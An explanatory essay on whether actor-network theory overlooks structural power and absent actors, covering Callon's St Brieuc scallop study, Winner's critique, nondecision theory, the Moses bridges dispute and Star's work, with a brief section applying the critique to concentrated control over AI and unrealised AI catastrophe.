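# Does actor-network theory overlook structural power and absent actors? The criticism and its bearing on AI risk

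## What is actor-network theory, and how does it explain power?

Actor-network theory, or ANT, is an approach in the social study of science and technology. Researchers who use it trace the ties among the people, devices, organisms and texts that make a machine, a scientific fact or an organisation work, in order to explain how it came to hold together. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law began it around 1980, and much of the early work came out of the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation at the École des Mines in Paris. Law (1992), in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, also calls it the sociology of translation and says it is concerned with "the mechanics of power".

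That description conflicts with the approach's reputation. Since at least 1991, when the American political theorist Langdon Winner attacked ANT and related approaches in technology studies, critics have complained that ANT researchers miss power. They say the researchers overlook the lasting power that comes with ownership or class, as well as the people whom a technology affects but who did not help make it. The founders thought ANT was a better way to study power than the older sociology, and their reasons go back to a dispute about what sociologists may take for granted.

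### Doubting society as well as nature

By the late 1970s many sociologists of science followed a rule of symmetry, which required them to explain true and false scientific beliefs in the same terms, without appealing to which turned out right. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, accepted the rule but objected that his colleagues applied it only to claims about nature, and not to claims about society. They treated solar neutrinos as open to dispute among scientists, then explained how the dispute ended by citing classes, professions or norms, as if everyone agreed on what those were. But sociologists dispute classes and norms as stubbornly as physicists dispute particles, so explanations based on "society" are no more secure than those based on "nature".

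Callon's remedy was to extend the doubt, so that the observer takes no side on either the science or what the actors believe about the society around them. The observer also uses one vocabulary for people and natural things, which Callon calls generalised symmetry, and draws no line between the two in advance. In practice, the researcher follows the actors, tracing the connections they make themselves instead of starting from ready-made social categories. Latour (1987) made this instruction the subtitle of *Science in Action*, "How to follow scientists and engineers through society". He later defended it in *Reassembling the Social*, arguing that the word "social" properly names a bundle of ties that has already settled, and that sociologists go wrong when they use it for a kind of material, like wood or steel.

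In ANT, an actor is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens in a network. ANT writers also use the word "actant", borrowed from semiotics, the study of signs and narratives. Law gives the example of an overhead projector, which helps shape the relation between lecturer and students because it amplifies the lecturer and gives the students little chance to answer back. He adds that treating people and things equally is an analytical stance and not an ethical claim; a sociologist can count projectors as actors and still hold that only people have rights.

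When a network runs smoothly, people treat it as a black box, attending to what goes in and what comes out and taking the inner workings for granted. Law calls this "punctualisation" and gives the example of BCCI, a bank that regulators shut down in 1991. A small trader had seen it as a place to pay in money, while fraud investigators saw a tangle of questionable transactions. Much ANT research tries to uncover a network's inner workings before it breaks down.

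### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Callon's 1986 paper is also the best example of the method in use. In the 1970s the scallop fishery at Brest, in Brittany, had almost disappeared after hard winters, starfish and year-round dredging, and the stock in St Brieuc Bay was shrinking too. At a conference in Brest in 1972, three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for ocean research, described the scallop farming they had seen in Japan. Farmers there let the larvae attach themselves to collectors hung in the sea, out of reach of predators, and later sowed the young shellfish on the sea bed to grow for two or three years.

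Nobody knew whether this would work in Brittany. The local species, *Pecten maximus*, differs from the Japanese one, and the fishermen had only seen adults in their dredges. Callon worked from the project's articles, reports and accounts of meetings, and from about twenty interviews with leading participants. He describes the project from the point of view of the three researchers, in four overlapping steps. Together these steps make up what he calls translation, the work by which one actor redefines the interests of others and comes to speak for them.

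Callon calls the first step problematisation. In their reports, the researchers set out who the other parties were and what they wanted. They described the fishermen as greedy in the short run but aware of their long-term interests, and their fellow scientists as knowing next to nothing about scallops but wishing to know more. They said the scallops would survive and multiply if something sheltered them. On this account, all three parties needed the answer to one question, whether *Pecten maximus* anchors itself, and could get it only through the researchers' programme. Callon calls such a position an obligatory passage point.

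The next step was interessement, a French word that Callon traces to the Latin for "to be in between". The researchers put something between each prospective ally and whatever else might lay claim to it. For the larvae, the barrier was physical. Fine-netted bags on a towline kept off starfish and dredges and stopped the young scallops from drifting away. For the fishermen, the researchers held meetings and presented graphs of the falling stock to the officers of the professional organisations, not to the fishermen at large. For their fellow scientists, they used conference papers.

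Enrolment is the bargaining that gets actors to accept the roles assigned to them. Four of the six towlines worked properly before various problems arose. The larvae attached best in the innermost parts of the bay, where tidal currents are weakest, and grew more slowly on straw, broom or vegetable horsehair, which packed too tightly for water to pass through. Callon describes "negotiations" with the scallops, but his notes warn against reading motives into the word. His analysis concerns how the parties involved define the scallops' behaviour, not why the scallops behave as they do. The scientific colleagues accepted that the larvae anchored, on condition that the researchers acknowledged earlier work. The fishermen's representatives looked on with amusement and agreed to everything in advance.

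The last step, mobilisation, establishes who counts as a spokesperson, an actor that speaks for others who are silent or absent. The researchers counted larvae, plotted the counts as curves, and presented the curves in an amphitheatre at Brest in November 1974. The three populations were present only through stand-ins.

| Whom the researchers spoke for | Who or what stood in for them | What the researchers could now assert |
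|---|---|---|
| The scallops of the bay | About a hundred larvae caught in nets | *Pecten maximus* anchors itself |
| The fishermen of St Brieuc | A few professional delegates | The fishermen want to restock the bay |
| Specialists in the field | The few colleagues who read the papers or came to the meetings | The results are valid |

Callon compares counting larvae to counting ballots, and writes of representation that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak."

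In the years that followed, the researchers put out their collectors and found them empty. The scallops from the one successful season lay on the floor of the bay inside a concrete belt until, one Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen went in and took them. The researchers' colleagues, the laboratory's director and the bodies that had agreed to pay all grew sceptical. Callon's account ends with the three researchers redesigning the collectors and planning a campaign to educate the fishermen. Elsewhere in the paper, he reports that ten years on the fishermen of the bay had become an organised group with privileges to protect, and that in 1984 they earned about £25,000 a year after expenses for five hours' work a week over six months. Callon treats this group as one of the results of the events he describes, whereas a sociologist of the older school would have started from the group and its interests.

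He also counts it as a merit that he included only actors the three researchers had themselves invoked. This is a strict way to keep the sociologist's assumptions out, but it also lets three interested parties decide who is included in the account. Much of the later criticism starts from this point.

### Power as a result

In the scallop study, the three researchers start with no power that could explain what follows. Callon writes that where they came from and why they acted matter little at that point. They gain influence through the four steps and lose much of it when the nets stay empty. ANT researchers generalise from cases like this one, treating power and social structure as results that need explaining and refusing to use either as a cause. In *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, Callon and Latour (1981) accordingly declined to decide in advance which actors are large and which are small,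 and treated size as something the actors themselves produce. Law writes that "Napoleons are no different in kind to small-time hustlers", and that if one of them is bigger, the sociologist should find out how that came about. He accepts that the powerful are powerful but argues that they have to keep themselves so, with means that can fail, and he would rather treat "structure" as a verb than as a noun. Durable materials help, though durability is itself a result, since prison walls hold prisoners only while there are guards. The hardest dispute about ANT is whether this approach can deal with structural power, which comes from lasting positions and dependencies rather than from any single act. Latour's own argument about power is a large part of that dispute.

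### The neighbour that critics attack at the same time

Much of the criticism also targets the social construction of technology (SCOT), an approach Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out in the mid-1980s. In a SCOT study, social groups interpret the same artifact differently, which Pinch and Bijker call its interpretive flexibility. The groups argue and bargain until one interpretation wins, which is called closure. The analyst explains the outcome by the groups and their interpretations, without appealing to what the artifact is really like or how well it works.

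Callon explains the difference in a note to the scallop paper. His list of actors includes more than social groups, and, more important to him, he does not take those groups as given, because who they are and what they want is under negotiation throughout. A SCOT analyst would explain the belief that scallops anchor by an agreement among biologists, fishermen and funders, and would treat the empty collectors as something for those groups to interpret. In Callon's account, the larvae have the same standing as the fishermen, and the agreement comes under strain when the larvae stop attaching themselves. The philosopher Philip Brey describes ANT as a hybrid for this reason. In *Artifacts as Social Agents* (2005), he explains that ANT treats artifacts as both real and constructed. They get their properties from their place in a network, and because the network contains more than people, their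 construction is not purely social.

Winner nonetheless used "social constructivism" for the whole family, including ANT, and Brey used it just as broadly in an earlier survey, *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*. Brey judged that Winner's charges were aimed mainly at SCOT but that most of them also apply to ANT. That seems fair, though the charges do not all fit ANT equally well. The objection that an analyst recognises only the groups that helped to build a technology applies directly to SCOT. An ANT researcher can also include other groups, and nonhumans such as larvae and tidal currents. But a researcher who follows only the builders will include only the actors that the builders identify.

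Critics also have to say which version of ANT they are criticizing, because an objection that is fair to the scallop study may not be fair to all later work. Latour told a conference on ANT and what might come after it that the words "actor", "network" and "theory" were all faulty, and that he had come to bury the theory. But others kept working on it, and in *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory*, Blok, Farías and Roberts (2020) collected 38 chapters from what they call a second generation of ANT scholars, including "Is ANT a critique of capital?" and "What about race?".

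### Two questions about AI

Artificial intelligence gives the criticism two hard cases. One is concentrated control over AI, where only a few firms, states or people can decide how advanced AI is built, supplied or used. A company that can cut its customers off from a system has power over them even if it never does so. This is unexercised power, a capacity to affect others that nobody is using. Callon's account, by contrast, describes its researchers entirely through what they did, such as writing reports, sinking lines and holding meetings.

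The other case is an AI catastrophe unprecedented in scale or kind, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems. It is an unrealized outcome, meaning that it could happen but has not. The scallop study does include one important non-event, the failure of the larvae to attach in the later years. Callon could include it because the researchers had hung collectors in the water and pulled them up empty. There is no agreed equivalent of the collector for this sort of catastrophe, and people who disagree about the danger also disagree about what would count as one.

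## What did Langdon Winner say was missing from the opened black box?

Winner (1993) adapted *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* from his presidential address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology. He first praised sociologists for bringing empirical rigour to the study of how people make science, and agreed that they were right to doubt any clean line between the social and the technical. He then asked what scholars give up by choosing this approach over the older one of Marx, Lewis Mumford and Heidegger. He wrote that "the box they reveal is still a remarkably hollow one," even though the sociologists had displayed a colourful crowd of actors inside it.

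Winner criticized social constructivism as a whole. He named Callon, Latour, Woolgar, Pinch and Bijker as members and mostly treated them as one school, though he conceded in a note that they differ. ANT counts nonhumans as actors and SCOT does not, so each of his four complaints needs checking against ANT separately.

### The four charges

Winner complained first that constructivists lose interest in a technology once it exists. They explain why it took its form and show that people could have built it differently, but say almost nothing about how it then affects people. His earlier essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) shows the kind of study he wanted. It traces the effects on growers and workers of the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers had been perfecting since the late 1940s. The harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton compared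 with picking by hand, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

This charge fits SCOT better than ANT. A strict SCOT analyst avoids saying that a machine has effects of its own. ANT researchers treat artifacts as things that act, and Brey points out that anything that acts can have unintended effects. ANT allows a study of what the harvester did to farmworkers, and Callon himself reported what the St Brieuc fishermen were earning ten years later. But researchers who set out to explain how a network came to hold together tend, out of habit, to stop once it does. By 1997, Brey found that constructivists were writing more about consequences than when Winner first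 made his criticism, though consequences were still not a main concern.

Winner next asked who decides which groups are relevant. SCOT analysts look for the "relevant social groups" that gave a technology its meaning, and he thought this left out people who had no say in a technology that affects them. His example was research on computer-integrated manufacturing, in which engineers use computers to link design, machining and scheduling. Factory workers had no part in this research, though it could change or abolish their jobs. A sociologist who interviewed everyone shaping the research would interview no workers, and the study would still look complete.

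ANT is exposed to this charge too, at least in the form Callon gave it in 1986, when he included only actors whom his three researchers had invoked. Susan Leigh Star and John Law raised a similar worry from inside or close to ANT at about the same time as Winner. ANT can partly address it with the idea of a script, which Madeleine Akrich and Latour introduced to describe the expectations about users that designers build into a device. Brey argues that an analyst can read the script to show whom a design shuts out. Latour had already done something like this with an automatic door closer. In a passage quoted in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999), he observes that such doors discriminate against very small and very old people, and against anyone carrying packages. So an ANT researcher can find excluded people without waiting for a designer to mention them, but the researcher still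 has to think to ask whom the device excludes, and the device has to exist. Scripts are less help with workers who were absent while engineers were still deciding what to build.

The third charge concerns causes deeper than the aims and manoeuvres of particular groups. Winner had in mind the cultural, intellectual and economic origins of technical choices, and the momentum that large technical systems acquire. The harvester illustrates the first. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry, and Winner accepted that there had been no plot. He blamed a decades-old pattern in which research at the American land-grant colleges had tended to favour large agricultural businesses. Someone who followed the developers around would meet well-meaning engineers and plant breeders, and could miss this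 pattern.

Part of this charge does not apply to ANT, whose researchers count currents and concrete as actors and so do not reduce technology to the wishes of social groups. The part about structure does apply, though Callon, Latour and Law had deliberately refused to use structure as a cause. An ANT researcher could reply that "a tendency to favour agribusiness" is a label for a great many grants, appointments and seed trials, and that the researcher's job is to trace them. That reply is fair only if someone traces them back through the decades before the first harvester, rather than starting the study in the developers' workshop.

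Brey thinks the charge about deeper causes is the only one of the four that finds a fault in the method. The others, in his view, complain about scope. Constructivists set out to explain technical change, and they can do so without studying impacts or excluded groups, though this makes their work less useful to philosophers and political critics. That seems right about impacts, but it is too generous about excluded groups. If the absence of workers helps to explain why computer-integrated manufacturing took the form it did, then a study that omits them has the explanation wrong, or at least incomplete.

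Winner's last charge was that constructivists offer no moral or political principle for judging one technology better than another, and he thought they rather looked down on people who did. He argued that this refusal to judge is itself a political stance, because setting aside the question of whose interests a technology serves leaves existing injustices undisturbed. In a constructivist reply, *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, Aibar (1996) granted that evaluation had not been the main subject of most constructivist work. Brey reports Bijker's defence that showing people how a technology could have been otherwise already helps them to challenge it. But Brey found no convincing evidence that such studies favour weaker groups, and cited cases collected by Sheila Jasanoff in which powerful actors had used them for their own ends.

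The charge is true of ANT, since Callon's observer takes no side on either the science or the society, but it need not seriously weaken the theory. A reader can take a neutral account of how the harvester came about and then condemn the result, and Brey recommends that philosophers use studies of scripts in this way. This fails only when the account has already left out the people the reader would be objecting for.

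### Issues that never come up

Winner drew his second charge from a dispute in American political science. Around 1960 the pluralists, the best known of whom was Robert Dahl, held that the way to find out who has power in a town is to pick some contested decisions and see who gets their way. Dahl did this for New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961), and found that different people prevailed on different issues, with no single elite behind them all.

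Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that the pluralists had begun their analysis too late. Someone who prevails in an open dispute has power, but so does someone who can confine politics to questions that do them no harm. They imagined a professor who is unhappy with a long-standing policy of his department and resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing. He may fear that colleagues will think him disloyal, expect to be in a minority of one, or know that any proposal of his would be sent to a committee and go no further. Because the minutes would record no dispute, a pluralist would find nothing in them to study.

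Bachrach and Baratz called such an outcome a nondecision. In *Power and Poverty* (1970) they defined it as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a latent or manifest challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. The term covers some visible acts, such as intimidating a complainant or sending a petition to a body that will bury it. It also covers the professor's case, in which nobody has to do anything because he has already guessed how others would react.

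Constructivist research closely resembles pluralist research. A SCOT analyst picks a controversy and asks whose interpretation prevailed, much as a pluralist picks a dispute and asks who won. Both begin after somebody has settled what is open to dispute, and neither has an obvious way to notice a dispute that failed to start. Callon's scallop study has the same limit, since the researchers he describes define the problem in the first of the four steps and his account includes no one who wanted a different problem.

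The pluralists Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger made the good objection that nobody can observe a nondecision. Countless things fail to happen in any town each year, and a researcher who picks out a few as significant may only be reporting his own opinion of what the town should have cared about. Silence is also ambiguous, since people who don't complain may be intimidated or may be content.

Bachrach and Baratz replied that the researcher should look for grievances. If people are complaining in private, or have tried to raise a matter and failed, there is something to explain. If a thorough search turns up no grievance, the researcher should presume that people consent. This rule ties the study of inaction to evidence, but it doesn't help when people have stopped complaining or never thought to complain.

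Matthew Crenson went further, in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He asked why many American cities with filthy air had never made a political issue of it, and he began with two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago. They were about equally polluted, though Gary had more than twice as many people. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962.

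Several steel companies operated in East Chicago, whereas one company, U.S. Steel, had founded Gary and dominated its economy. Crenson looked for what U.S. Steel had done to stop pollution control and found very little. It did not campaign against an ordinance. Its executives would agree with worried citizens that the smoke was terrible, then do nothing for or against regulation. One activist thought an open fight might have made some progress. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power had been enough to delay regulation. People in Gary anticipated its displeasure and left the issue alone for years. When the town finally drew up an ordinance, its drafters took account of what they supposed the company would accept. Steven Lukes later drew heavily on this case in arguing that power can exist without anyone exercising it.

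Two towns are weak evidence for a general claim, so Crenson also used interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities. Where those leaders said industry had a lot of power, air pollution was less likely to have become an issue, even after he accounted for how dirty the air was.

Crenson's design answers most of the pluralist objection. He did not have to assume that Gary ought to have worried about its air, because the smoke was measurable and neighbouring East Chicago had acted on it. East Chicago shows what could have happened in Gary, and the interviews suggest why it did not. But the ownership of the mills was not the only difference between the towns. Gary was much larger and had the stronger party organisation, which Crenson thought had an effect of its own. He also measured power by what informants said about it. And people in a one-company town may have preferred secure jobs to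 clean air, in which case their silence was partly a choice, though U.S. Steel's position had created that choice.

An ANT researcher who went to Gary in 1955 to follow the actors would have found executives who nodded, a few frustrated citizens, and few texts, meetings or alliances to trace. ANT could still study the case, since a reformer who gave up is an actor and leaves traces, and Crenson found some by asking. But a researcher needs a reason to ask, and Crenson's came from comparing Gary with East Chicago. Following the actors in Gary alone would not have provided it.

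Winner adopted the argument about nondecisions without making the comparison that makes it convincing. His remark about computer-integrated manufacturing shows that workers were absent. To show that their absence shaped the technology, he would have needed a comparison case, as East Chicago was in the original argument. Here, that would be a manufacturing programme in which workers took part and which came out differently.

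### Robert Moses's bridges

Winner had also offered an example in which power seemed plainly visible, and it caused more argument than any of his four charges. It comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, his most cited article according to the committee that awarded him the Bernal Prize, an annual award in science and technology studies. About two hundred overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York, are unusually low, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, but poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, could not get there by bus. Moses also vetoed a railway extension that would have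 brought them by train. Winner took the story, including the claim that Moses acted out of class and racial prejudice, from Robert Caro's 1974 biography *The Power Broker*.

Steve Woolgar, who had written *Laboratory Life* with Latour, attacked this reading in 1991. In a passage Joerges quotes at length, he complained that Winner treated one effect of the bridges as settled fact. Constructivists hold that what a technology does is itself open to dispute, so an analyst should study the rival accounts of the bridges rather than pick one. Latour agreed with Winner that things should be taken seriously, but thought their power came from the other things they were connected to. A low bridge keeps people out only where they depend on buses, and it would stop a millionaire's luxury coach just as well. Latour's view, not Woolgar's, is the ANT position. An analyst who holds it can still say that the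 bridges kept people out, but would also look for what else had to be in place for them to do so.

Winner answered Woolgar at the end of the 1993 article, and his accusation of a political stance that leaves injustice undisturbed is part of that dispute. A scholar who never decides whether the bridges kept anyone from the beach cannot object to their having done so. This is a strong political point, but it doesn't show that the bridges did keep people from the beach, which is what Woolgar had questioned.

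Elam (1994) also criticized Winner, in *Anti anticonstructivism or laying the fears of a Langdon Winner to rest*. He adapted the title from "Anti Anti-Relativism", a lecture by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz against people who were frightened of relativism. Elam held that Winner's anticonstructivism was more destructive than the constructivism it opposed, and he set Geertz's optimism against Winner's fear that the new sociology meant the end of serious intellectual work. This may answer Winner's fear, but it gives no reason to think that workers had a voice in computer-integrated manufacturing, or that a study which left them out was sound.

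Winner replied to Elam in the same issue. In Joerges's wry summary, the exchange ended with Woolgar pleased to have persuaded Winner that everything comes down to rhetoric. Winner told Joerges in December 1994, referring to the Moses article, "My point is not explanatory, it is about political choices." That defence protects the bridge story from historians but weakens his criticism of constructivists. His charges about excluded groups and deeper causes concern explanation, and he can hardly fault constructivists for explaining technology badly while declining to explain it himself. Joerges made much the same objection, noting that Winner goes on offering explanations whatever he says about them.

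Joerges, a German sociologist, had meanwhile checked the story. By 1998 the citation index for social science journals listed 151 citations of Winner's essay, and writers had been embellishing the story. One German author wrote that Winner himself had discovered the bridges, on motorways that were the only route to the beach. When Joerges went back to Caro, he found that the claim about Moses's intention rested on two conversations, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other with Lee Koppelman, a planner. Koppelman recalled, decades after the parkways opened, measuring a bridge with a yardstick and getting eleven feet at the kerb. Joerges could find no earlier source for the claim.

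The physical barrier also seemed weaker than Winner had suggested. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, so people without cars had other routes to the beaches. A bigger problem for Winner's account was that American parkways banned buses and lorries. The ban dated from the nineteenth century, when park authorities designed such roads for light carriages and wanted to keep heavy wagons off them. Moses could hardly have allowed buses on his parkways even if he had wanted to. Engineers who corresponded with Joerges found the low bridges unsurprising, since nobody had a reason to pay for height that no permitted vehicle needed. Joerges still called Moses a "structural racist" whose policies left race and class relations as they were, and noted that Jones Beach stayed white anyway.

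Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied that the bridge story was an urban legend that nobody could ever finally confirm or debunk, and they read Joerges as claiming to have debunked it. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied this, writing that his own version was contestable too and that Moses's intentions played no significant part in his argument. He wanted to warn teachers to handle such parables with care, and to dispute Winner's general claim that designers can build lasting social relations into things. In his view, a bridge gets its power from the rules and rights of use that people attach to it, and seldom from its shape.

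He was right to leave the history open, because later measurements complicate it. The historian Thomas Campanella compared the clearances of 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period with those of the 20 original ones on Moses's Southern State Parkway. The Moses bridges were substantially lower, as Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports from a fact check in the *Washington Post*. If buses were barred from parkways generally, the ban cannot explain why these bridges are lower than the rest. The measurements don't show Moses's motive, so Caro's story remains possible, as do other explanations such as cost or Moses's taste in landscape. Campanella had long doubted the story while thinking Moses plainly a bigot, as he explains in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. Another historian, Peter Shulman, told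 the *Post* that the story had been largely debunked, according to Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, but Campanella's figures make "unproven" the better word.

Winner therefore loses his clearest example of a prejudice deliberately built into concrete. This weakens his argument less than one might expect, because he had already said in 1980 that nobody need look for a conspiracy. He pointed to disabled Americans, whom the design of buses, pavements and plumbing had shut out of public life more through neglect than intention. His example of the tomato harvester did not depend on anyone intending harm either.

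The corrected history may illustrate Winner's 1993 charges better than the original story does. On Joerges's account, Moses needed no scheme to keep buses off his parkways, because the ban was in place before he took the job. Joerges mentions no one who challenged it on Long Island, but bus operators did challenge it on the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, George Washington's home. They argued that the road followed an old horse-drawn trolley route and that tourists arriving by train had no other way to get there, and after long and heated debate they won. This looks a little like the contrast between East Chicago and neighbouring Gary. The same rule applied on Long Island and on the Mount Vernon road, and it became an issue where an organised interest had something to gain by attacking it. Joerges does not make this comparison, and two roads would not prove the pattern. But it suggests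 studying who could have contested the ban, and what stopped them, before guessing at what Moses was thinking.

It would also mean asking the passengers. Caro's story came from an engineer and a planner. Joerges consulted engineers, historians and a specialist in scenic roads, and he admits that he relied on correspondents' impressions of who uses Jones Beach now. None of the witnesses Joerges names, on either side, speaks as someone who tried to get to the beach without a car.

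## Who drops out of the account when researchers follow the actors?

The bus passengers who never spoke in the dispute over Moses's bridges are absent actors, people who are affected by a technology but do not appear in the account of how it came about. Such people are missing for different reasons, although critics of ANT tend to group them together. A remedy that brings some of them back into the account may do nothing for the rest.

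Some people do the work while someone else gets the credit, as when a technician's results appear under the laboratory director's name. Others have to live with a standard designed for a different sort of person. A technology can also change the lives of people nobody consulted, like the factory workers in Winner's example. Some of the people a technology will affect do not exist yet.

ANT researchers can argue in each case that they only chose the wrong examples, and that better ones would fix the omission. But more examples won't help if the rule of following the actors itself leads researchers away from the missing people.

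### Pasteur as an executive

The American sociologist Susan Leigh Star addressed this in an essay subtitled "on being allergic to onions", published in *A Sociology of Monsters*, a collection edited by Law (1991). She was sympathetic to ANT and valued its lesson that any technology could have turned out differently, but she criticized ANT researchers over whose position they describe the world from.

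Star begins with three people who each have several selves. A company executive wears a hard hat on the factory floor, talks statistics in the boardroom and plays with his children at weekends. A girl's personality has split under abuse. A Chicana lesbian writes about her white father for readers who identify as brown, lesbian or feminist. Star likens the Pasteur of Latour's study to the executive. Pasteur offers farmers healing, statisticians a way to account for their data and public health workers a theory of disease, and he builds a small empire by joining their interests.

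Star accepts that this is a real kind of power, but it depends on delegation. Other people do much of the work, and the man in the middle gets the credit. A study that keeps Pasteur in the middle repeats that attribution when it should explain it, and so overlooks his secretaries, technicians, wife and associates. Star calls what they do invisible work, and says that anyone who recovers it will find a very different network.

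Latour had a partial defence, since, as Law points out, his Pasteur is an effect of alliances, great only because of everything that supports him. That should lead researchers to study the technicians, but it doesn't require them to. Star observed that her colleagues could describe translation from the scientist's point of view, but much less well from the technician's and hardly at all from the janitor's. Some critics suspected that this was no accident, while others attributed it to the surviving records. Both could be right, since scientists leave behind papers and letters and janitors seldom do.

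Star also thought that leaving out this labour spoils explanations. Economists had been puzzled by firms that bought expensive information technology and then saw their productivity fall. One of them, Paul David, compared this with the start of the twentieth century, when productivity dipped in the same way as industry switched to the electric dynamo. Star replied that there was no puzzle, because if nobody counts the work of keeping a new system going, the cost of that work will show up as lost productivity. She did not measure this work, so her argument shows only that the omission could have misled economists.

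Workers whose labour is credited to someone else drop out because of the cases researchers choose. Pasteur's technicians, for example, already have ties to him, so a researcher who followed one around the laboratory would be doing orthodox ANT. Bowker and Star (2002) do something close to this in *How things (actor-net)work*. They keep ANT's vocabulary but ask who does the hard labour behind technologies that seem to work by magic, and they remark that theorists have neglected this labour as badly as employers have underpaid it.

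### The onions

Star could not eat raw or lightly cooked onions. Once, when she was late for a meeting, she ordered a McDonald's hamburger without them and waited forty-five minutes while the staff quickly served everyone around her. Some months later the same request took half an hour, and her companions had finished eating by the time her food came. After that she ordered what everyone else ordered and scraped the onions off with a plastic knife.

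She called the allergy a very minor disability, and found it useful for that reason, because it revealed small burdens that usually go unnoticed. McDonald's changes its menu for groups large enough to affect its sales, and added salad bars for that reason, but people with her allergy are not such a group. Ordinary restaurants were little better. She estimated that when she asked for no onions, she got some anyway about four times in five, and she often spent half a meal searching her plate for them. The standard did not fit her, and all the resulting inconvenience fell on her. She placed her experience on a continuum with the far more serious exclusion of people in wheelchairs.

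People can also use a standard without quite fitting it. Star cites research by Wendy Martyna on the English use of "he" to mean anyone. Women understood the usage but, unlike men, could not picture themselves in the example.

Star concluded that no network is stable for everyone, "not even McDonald's", so a researcher can choose what to explain. In 1984, Law had described how McDonald's sorts consumers into classes and appeals to the supposed interests of each. Star proposed starting instead from the non-user, who gets nothing from the chain but still drives past its restaurants and knows its jingle. She proposed this because people whom an arrangement does not suit are better placed to notice that it could have been different, not because she wanted McDonald's to create a special menu for her.

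Star made a similar objection to Latour's article on the automatic door closer. Latour had written, in the character of a technologist, that the device does its job well if one puts aside maintenance and the few groups it discriminates against. Star answered that there was no analytic reason to put them aside and every reason not to.

The hamburger story also raises a difficulty that Star does not spell out. On her early visits she was an actor in ANT's sense, because her order interrupted the restaurant's routine. Once she learned to scrape off the onions herself, she took on all the work of accommodating her allergy and stopped making a difference to how the restaurant ran. A researcher watching the kitchen would then have had no reason to record her.

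Official records can hide people in the same way. In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) looks at the boxes on forms marked "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". The standard classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 such categories for jobs that too few people held to merit an entry, and she points out that a prime minister's job is insignificant by this rule. Star also met a homeless man in San Diego who sold his prescribed HIV drugs to buy food. He appeared in the statistics as a patient receiving treatment, so someone who followed the records would have wrongly concluded that he was being treated.

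A researcher can use ANT's ordinary tools to follow the diner, the waiter who doesn't believe her, the knife and the onion, so strictly speaking the fault is again in the choice of cases. But the method doesn't help the researcher choose that diner. Star found the case because she was allergic to onions herself. McDonald's had no category for customers with her allergy, so following its connections would not have led a researcher to one.

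### What Law conceded

Law accepted much of this criticism in his introduction to the same book. He wrote that sociologists had founded their subject on class and then slowly learned something about ethnicity, gender, age and disability. He described much of the best research on science and technology as "more or less blind" to these inequalities, and thought the critics who had said so were at least partly right.

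Law traced one source of the blindness to the rule of following the actors. In his example, the historian Thomas Hughes studied the growth of electric power systems between the 1880s and the 1930s by following Thomas Edison from research on light bulbs to the price of cable to the lobbying of city politicians. Law admired the result because it showed that Edison handled technology, money and politics as a single problem. But it also meant that Edison in effect chose what Hughes looked at, and whatever does not concern the person at the centre tends to "melt from view". Law thought it unlikely that Edison cared about gender, so a history that keeps to Edison's concerns will include little about it.

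Law described a separate sampling problem. Researchers choose to study heroes, big men, important organisations and major projects. They have reasons for this. Showing that a great man has to struggle like everyone else makes him look less great, and the powerful do shape more of the world than the unsuccessful. But a researcher who studies only people who expect to succeed will come to see things as managers do, and will miss how a difference of degree can turn into a difference of kind. Law imagines two computers, an IBM and an Acorn, of similar price and quality. If everyone buys the IBM, compatibility starts to matter more than price or quality, and Acorn owners have problems that IBM owners never face.

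Law thought these problems could be fixed. He argued that researchers should study victims as well as heroes, ask how their fates came to differ, and avoid following anyone too faithfully. He said "follow the actors" was a good slogan for unsettling sociologists' habits, but that they shouldn't take it literally.

This would correct the sampling, but it is less clear that it would recover what the actors don't care about. A researcher who follows Edison's cook instead of Edison will escape Edison's blind spots but acquire the cook's. According to UCSC Science & Justice's *The State of Science & Justice* (2011), Geoffrey Bowker, Star's partner and collaborator, said in a lecture after her death that her work demonstrated that following the actors is the worst thing a sociologist of science can do, because actors are all equally blind to what happens in the system. He said the sociologist should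 listen for silences instead. "Equally" goes too far, since Star herself understood her problem with onions long before any restaurant did.

Bowker's remark does hold, however, for some people in the early AIDS epidemic. In her 2010 article, Star says it took years for most public health officials to recognise publicly that bisexual men were passing the disease to their wives and girlfriends. Many of these women knew nothing about their partners' other relationships or about the early symptoms. A researcher who followed the officials would not have reached the women, and following the women would not have helped either, because they had no idea that they had anything to do with the epidemic.

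The virus had made it. An ANT researcher is free to follow a virus, but nobody could follow this one until scientists could detect it. Star dates the discovery of a blood marker to 1985.

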